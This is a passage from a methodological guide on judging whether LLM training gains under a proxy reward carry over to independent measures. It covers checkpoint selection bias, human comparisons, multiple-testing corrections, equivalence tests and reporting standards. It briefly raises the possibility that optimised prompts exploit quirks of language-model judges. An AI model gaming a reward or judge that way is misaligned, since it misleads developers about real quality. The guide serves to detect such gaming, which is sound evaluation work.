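The number of training runs grows quickly, since three rewards with three seeds each already require nine. Human ratings are usually too expensive to use as a reward, but the company can still add them to the grid as a column. If it uses the grid to choose a reward, every measure that influenced the choice becomes part of the optimisation.

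### Choosing a checkpoint

The second judge's score is highest at step 200, so the company might release that checkpoint and report a gain of 0.8. The second judge would then no longer be an unoptimised measure, because the company would have used its score to choose the checkpoint, just as best-of-n uses a score to choose a reply.

Even if all 16 checkpoints were equally good, one would score highest by luck. The expected maximum of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If each checkpoint's average has a standard error of 0.15 points, the winner's score will be about 0.27 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when checkpoints share errors, as neighbouring ones usually do, and when the test uses more tickets.

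Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

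Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. Sampling error alone would produce errors close to that size. If the difference between two versions has a variance of 0.2 per question, the standard error over 64 questions is √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points, so the test needs a large set of fresh questions.

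The company should therefore fix its choice of checkpoint before looking at the final measure. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends comparing the chosen checkpoint with the last one. In its mathematics experiments, larger validation sets led to better choices, but it remained unclear whether the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one.

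A final measure is most informative if both its inputs and its scorer are new. Scoring new tickets with the second judge would remove the effect of luck on the tickets used to select the checkpoint, but the scores would still reflect any quirks of that judge that the selection favoured. For the support assistant, staff could do the final measurement by comparing replies to tickets that arrived after the company chose the checkpoint.

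### What new inputs establish on their own

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on new topics using the same reward it had been optimised for. The agent searches a collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. An optimiser repeatedly rewrote the agent's two system prompts, using 24 tasks to propose changes and another 24 to select the best version. The reward combined a check of the answer with language-model judgements of whether the cited sources were relevant and supported the claims.

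| Tasks | Original prompts | Optimised prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 used for selection | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 24 used to propose changes | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.090 |
| 500 on 254 new topics | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The gain on new topics has a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. Two further optimisation runs gained 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky run.

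Lumer and colleagues conclude that most of the drop from 0.202 to 0.079 came from selecting a winner on 24 tasks with a noisy judge. Memorisation does not seem to be the main cause. Nearly half of the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers, but the gain on those same questions was only 0.090. The company would make the same selection error if it reported its second judge's peak.

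Testing on new topics rules out overfitting to the old ones, but the prompt could still be exploiting the judges' quirks. The answer check is the most objective part of the reward. On 200 new tasks, 12 answers went from failing this check to passing it and 6 went from passing to failing, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Other checks in the study give some reassurance. The reports stayed at about 3,200 tokens, although the study measured only six queries per prompt. On 12 tasks, the gain was 0.129 when scored by a judge from another company and 0.069 when scored by the original judges. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions and agreed with the judges on about four in five. The labelling tests the judges' accuracy, but nobody asked readers whether the new reports were better.

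The team's most useful control was the winning prompt with its memorised answers removed, leaving only general rules such as making one claim per citation. On 100 new tasks, this version gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. The difference was within the margin of error, so a developer might get much of the benefit by writing such rules by hand.

### Comparing replies with human raters

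For the staff comparison, the company shows each rater a ticket with two replies, one from the starting assistant and one from the chosen checkpoint. Pairing the replies removes the effect of some tickets being easier than others. The raters shouldn't know which system wrote which reply, and the replies should appear in random order. Raters also need the relevant help page and enough time to read it.

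The number of comparisons depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. If the new reply wins a share 0.5 + δ of the comparisons, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

n = (1.96 + z)²/(4δ²)

where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the preference (80% power) and 1.28 for a 90% chance. For a 55% win rate, δ is 0.05, so the company needs about 784 comparisons for 80% power. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the 90% version as 2.63/δ², or about 1,050.

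| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,575 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,052 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 88 | 117 |

These numbers exclude ties. If raters can't choose between the replies 30% of the time, the company needs 1,120 comparisons to get 784 with a winner.

It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest gain that would justify releasing the new assistant than on a win rate estimated from a pilot. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons for this purpose, but that is too few for a precise estimate. With 50 comparisons, an observed win rate of 56% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%. A pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and seeing how common ties are.

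The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent. Eight raters judging the same 98 tickets produce 784 judgements of only 98 pairs of replies. If judgements of the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, these are equivalent to 784/(1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 327, independent judgements. Using 784 different tickets would be far better, and spreading them over many raters prevents one person's tastes from dominating. The analysis should allow for differences among raters and among tickets.

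Ranking several systems may require a large panel of raters. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, the ranking of five systems stabilised with about 200 raters.

Measuring results in actual use takes even more data. The company can randomly assign incoming tickets to the old or the new assistant and count the customers who write again within a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share who write again from 20% to 18%, it needs about 6,000 customers for each version.

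### Testing several measures at once

Testing more measures raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company tests ten independent measures at the 5% level and training has changed none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is usually lower when the measures are related, but still above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten measures, each needs a p-value below 0.005. The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m for m tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Neither correction requires independent measures. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied both to the same evaluation data and found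 that the choice between them could change which decision rule passed.

The support company has four measures left that played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

| Measure | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity score | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| Staff preference | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Significant |
| Repeat contacts | 0.030 | 0.025 | Not significant |
| Contradictions | 0.200 | None, because the procedure has stopped | Not significant |

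Bonferroni would require 0.0125 for all four and accept only the clarity score, which comes from the same model as the reward.

For confidence intervals based on fewer than 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction. The correction sets the significance level for each of m intervals to 1 − 0.95^(1/m), which is 0.0051 for ten intervals.

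The company has to decide which tests belong together before it sees any p-values, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) does for its model comparisons. Otherwise it could drop unpromising measures to make the threshold easier to meet. Correcting for more tests also requires more data. The Bonferroni correction roughly doubles the sample needed when there are 40 comparisons, and with ten measures it raises the 784 staff comparisons to about 1,330. A company that can't collect that many can name staff preference as its one main measure in advance, test it at the full 5% level, and report the others as exploratory.

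## How should flat, mixed or contrary results be read and reported?

The support company's tests were inconclusive on two measures, contradictions and repeat contacts. Inconclusive, flat, falling or conflicting results each have several possible explanations. The company can test most of these explanations on replies it already has.

### Is a flat result really flat?

Suppose staff compare 200 pairs of replies and prefer the trained assistant's in 102, a win rate of 51%. The standard error is √(0.51 × 0.49/200), or 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 58%. The company hasn't shown that the old and new replies are equally good, because staff in general might clearly prefer either.

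To show that, the company needs an equivalence test. It sets a margin, as it did for contradictions, then tests the claim that the new assistant is worse by at least that margin and the claim that it is better by at least that margin. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it can conclude that the true difference is smaller than the margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin gives the same answer. The table uses the same win rate, with a margin of 5 percentage points either side of 50%.

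| Comparisons | Win rate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 51% | 44.1% to 57.9% | 45.2% to 56.8% | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 51% | 48.8% to 53.2% | 49.2% to 52.8% | Yes |
| 20,000 | 51% | 50.3% to 51.7% | 50.4% to 51.6% | Yes |

With 20,000 comparisons, the preference is statistically significant but too small to matter by the company's own standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports real cases of this. Four of 12 models had detectably different scores in the two languages, with gaps of at most 4.8 points, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

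The choice of margin needs a reason, because a reader who thinks 4.8 points is a lot will not find that test reassuring. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners used a five-point scale to rate outputs from a small model trained by reinforcement learning and from GPT-4o mini. The 90% interval for the difference in ratings was 0.002 to 0.229. This was within the chosen margin of 0.25, so the models counted as equivalent, but they would not have with a margin of 0.2.

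*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin its data support, which is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. For the 51% win rate, this margin is 6.8 points with 200 comparisons and 2.8 points with 2,000. Readers can then decide whether the margin is small enough by their own standard.

Developers often claim equivalence without any such test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 public claims that a compressed model, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

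### Ceilings and insensitive measures

Even a narrow interval around zero doesn't show that the assistant stayed the same, because the scores may have had little room to rise. If 97% of the original replies already pass a politeness check, training can add at most 3 points. A plot of the original scores will show this problem, and testing on harder tickets will leave more room for improvement. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applied equivalence tests to eight models clustered at the top of its scale, with a margin of 5 points because the next group scored 30 to 48 points lower. Models that pass such a test could still differ on harder questions.

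The highest score a model can reach on a benchmark can also be below the maximum on its scale. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that reject correct programs, so a model can keep improving after its score has stopped rising.

A measure may also fail to detect the quality that changed. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested a standard scoring method on documents they knew to be different. (This is not the Kim team that tested reward-model benchmarks.) They took Korean translations of English texts and built mixed versions, each combining segments from several translation systems. Professional translators saw whole documents and scored each segment out of 100.

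The coherent documents averaged 86.1 and the mixed ones 86.9, which is equivalent within the team's margin of 3 points. Fourteen automatic metrics also gave equivalent scores. But when three raters saw both versions of a passage and had to choose which read like the work of a single consistent translator, they picked the coherent version 87% of the time. People could see the difference, but they couldn't record it on a form that covered one segment at a time. A developer who succeeded in training a system to translate more consistently could therefore still get a flat score on this form.

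The support company can test its contradiction check in the same way. Staff take 100 replies that agree with the help pages and insert one false statement into each, such as a wrong refund deadline. If the check catches only 30 of the 100, a flat contradiction rate is weak evidence that accuracy held steady. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so even a high catch rate should be confirmed on real replies.

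Language-model judges have a further limit that extra tickets can't remove. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score more than 40 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. The smallest difference between two systems that such a benchmark can reliably detect is roughly

1.96 √(2(a/number of questions + b/number of judges))

where a reflects how much the systems' relative scores vary between questions, and b how much they vary between judges. (The full formula has two more terms, which shrink as either number grows.) With one judge, b stays the same size however many questions the developer adds. Across four sets of questions at their usual sizes, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28.

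Results from a single judge can still measure that judge's preference precisely, but they can't show whether other judges would share it, which is the purpose of a carry-over test. Anand's figures may overstate how much judges would disagree in the support company's case, because the panel included a deliberately weak judge, and judges may disagree less about two versions of one assistant than about unrelated systems.

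### Gains and losses that cancel

A flat average can hide many changes in individual replies. Singh compressed the same model with two methods and tested both versions on 1,000 school maths problems. Their average scores were 0.58 points apart, but on average 9.1% of the problems were solved by the first version alone and 8.5% by the second alone. In public records of compressed models, accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the original and compressed models got different questions right.

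Some of this turnover is noise, since an assistant that samples its words may answer the same ticket correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The company can measure the noise by running the original assistant twice on the same tickets. If the verdict changes for 4% of tickets between those runs and for 4.4% after training, noise could account for nearly all of the turnover. If it changes for 15% after training, the company should look for types of ticket, such as refunds or long complaints, on which the assistant has become better or worse.

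Turnover also determines how many items an equivalence test needs. For the two compressed models, Singh calculates that a test with a margin of 2 points would need 2,730 problems to give two truly equal models an 80% chance of passing. The formula underestimates the number needed, since 2,730 problems would give them only about a 60% chance. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780.

### When a measure falls

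Suppose the company also scores each reply by its similarity to replies that staff wrote last year, and the average falls from 0.62 to 0.51. The new replies may be worse. To check, the company can take the 50 tickets whose scores fell most and have experienced staff compare the old and new replies without knowing which is which. If staff find missing steps or wrong advice in the new replies, the fall reflects real harm.

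The measure may instead penalise a good change. Staff can test this by making the same kind of change to 50 old replies that training produced, for example by adding the exact name of each menu. If other staff prefer the edited replies but their similarity scores drop, the measure is penalising an improvement. ROUGE similarly penalised the OpenAI summariser that people preferred. Overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro also reject working programs for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned.

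A score can also fall because of a change that improves something the company wants more. Longer replies take longer to read, but the company may accept that if fewer customers have to write again. It can test whether the extra length is necessary by training with a length limit. If replies become shorter and the other gains remain, the extra length was unnecessary. If the gains disappear, the company faces a trade-off, and evidence alone can't decide which quality matters more. Its choice will be more credible if it ranked its priorities before seeing the results.

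Developers have an incentive to question a measure only when it falls. The same edits and blind comparisons can also reveal when a measure has risen for bad reasons, so the company should apply them whether the measure rises or falls.

### When measures disagree

Two averages can conflict even when the measures agree about individual outputs, so the company should look at individual replies before trying to reconcile the averages. Suppose helpfulness rises on average across 2,000 new tickets, while 50 replies start to contradict the help pages and 38 stop doing so. The company then checks how the helpfulness scores changed for the 50 that got worse. If helpfulness rose for 65% of all replies and the two measures are unrelated, it should have risen for about 33 of these 50.

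If the judge's score rose for 45 of these replies, the judge is rewarding the false statements or something that comes with them. If it rose for only 10, both measures show that these replies got worse, and the averages conflict because of gains on other tickets. In the translation experiment with COMET, a similar check traced the conflict to about a third of the sentences.

Someone then has to read the replies, including some on which the measures disagree most. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by examining individual tasks. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one with its tests and a reference solution. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, while AI agents working with a researcher identified 200. OpenAI could not have found these faults from the benchmark's average pass rate, which had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight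 months.

Counting how many measures improved and how many got worse is a poor way to interpret mixed results. Gehrmann asked language models whether articles supported their summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, although human annotators agreed only 73% of the time. The two models were probably relying on similar features, and a model trained specifically for the task did better than either. When two general judges disagree with one specialised check, both judges may be making the same mistake.

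### What to put in the report

The tables below are a sample report for the support assistant. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Helpfulness score from 0 to 10; the judge's name, version and prompt are attached |
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning, 200 steps, KL divergence of 2.1 over whole replies |
| Checkpoint rule | Highest second-judge score among 16 checkpoints, on 500 tickets not used below |
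| Conditions | Same tickets, instructions, length limit and help pages before and after |
| Repeats and control | Two more runs raised the second judge's score by 0.6 and 0.9; random rewards raised it by 0.3 |
| Measures examined | Eight, all shown below |
| Departures from plan | Similarity to old replies added after training |
| Examples | Both replies to 20 tickets drawn at random, plus the 10 largest falls on each automatic measure |

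| Measure | Shared with the reward | Before | After | Change (95% interval) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | Everything except the tickets | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 (1.4 to 1.6) | Rose; +0.4 at equal length |
| Clarity score | Same judge model | 7.10 | 7.23 | +0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | Rose slightly |
| Second judge | Preference for length; also chose the checkpoint | 6.1 | 6.8 | +0.7 (0.6 to 0.8) | Rose, but not unoptimised |
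| Replies with a contradiction | Little | 8.0% | 8.6% | +0.6 points (−0.3 to +1.5) | Undecided |
| Staff preference for new replies | Possibly preference for length | 50% if equal | 54.3% | +4.3 points (0.8 to 7.8) | Preferred |
| Customers who write again | Little | 20.0% | 18.4% | −1.6 points (−3.0 to −0.2) | Not significant after correction |
| Similarity to old replies | Little | 0.62 | 0.51 | −0.11 (−0.12 to −0.10) | Fell; also falls when staff add useful steps |
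| Average words | Judge favours length | 90 | 130 | +40 (38 to 42) | Rose |

The rise in contradictions is not significant, but its interval extends past the company's 1-point margin, so the company can't report that accuracy was unaffected.

If a report left out the measures that fell or were inconclusive, the same training run would look like an unqualified success. A summary index can mislead in a similar way, as the transferability index for maths training did when one benchmark supplied nearly all of its value. Reports should therefore show the raw scores beside the index. Random examples matter because developers who choose examples by hand tend to choose flattering ones.

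Developers should take the starting scores from their own tests. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on openly available models, found that 22 copied at least some comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the comparison models under a single setup, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Anand similarly found that fewer than a quarter of 628 research papers stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

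### What existing standards ask for

The standards described here for reporting AI evaluations are all voluntary or still proposals. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), provides a checklist for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and much of the checklist applies to other evaluations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, gives general advice. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of AI institutes, covers automated tests but not the interpretation of results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval* that evaluators register their plans in advance, partly to expose selective reporting.

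| Item in the sample report | Standards that ask for it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | McCaslin and colleagues, with the number of runs; ISED, for almost all evaluations |
| Exact version tested | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED |
| Human checks of automated scores | NAAIMES, on a representative sample; McCaslin and colleagues and ISED ask evaluators to disclose any checks |
| Departures from the plan | Carro and colleagues |
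| Example outputs | McCaslin and colleagues, who ask for one test item and response, with no requirement to choose it at random |

The STREAM checklist, ISED's advice and the model summaries proposed in *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) all omit what reward the developer optimised, how hard, how it chose the checkpoint and what each measure shares with the reward. The sample cards in *EvalCards* link each score to a benchmark, a metric and a prompting method, but have no column for uncertainty or for the score before training. These standards describe a finished model, so a carry-over report has to add these details to describe what changed and why.

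Even basic details are often missing from published results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. NIST, the US standards agency, opened draft guidance for comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The guidance includes a section on analysing and reporting results, and may fill some of the gaps.

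### Matching the claim to the evidence

A result's summary sentence should claim no more than the best evidence supports. The table gives four such sentences, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The reward rose." | A higher score from the training judge on new inputs |
| "The gain carried over to a separately built measure." | A gain, beyond that from random rewards, on a measure that played no part in training or selection |
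| "People preferred the new outputs." | A blind comparison on new inputs, with enough independent judgements |
| "Users were better served." | Random assignment in real use, a better outcome for users, and any harms within margins set in advance |

The support company can write the third sentence, as long as it says that the people were its own staff and gives the win rate of 54%. It can't use the second sentence for its second judge, because it used that judge to choose the checkpoint. It also can't write the fourth sentence, because the fall in repeat contacts was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and contradictions may have increased by more than the company's limit.

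Flat results need equally careful wording. From "Contradictions rose by 0.6 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.5", a manager can see that the company needs to check more tickets before release. It would be wrong to report this result as "Contradictions did not change".
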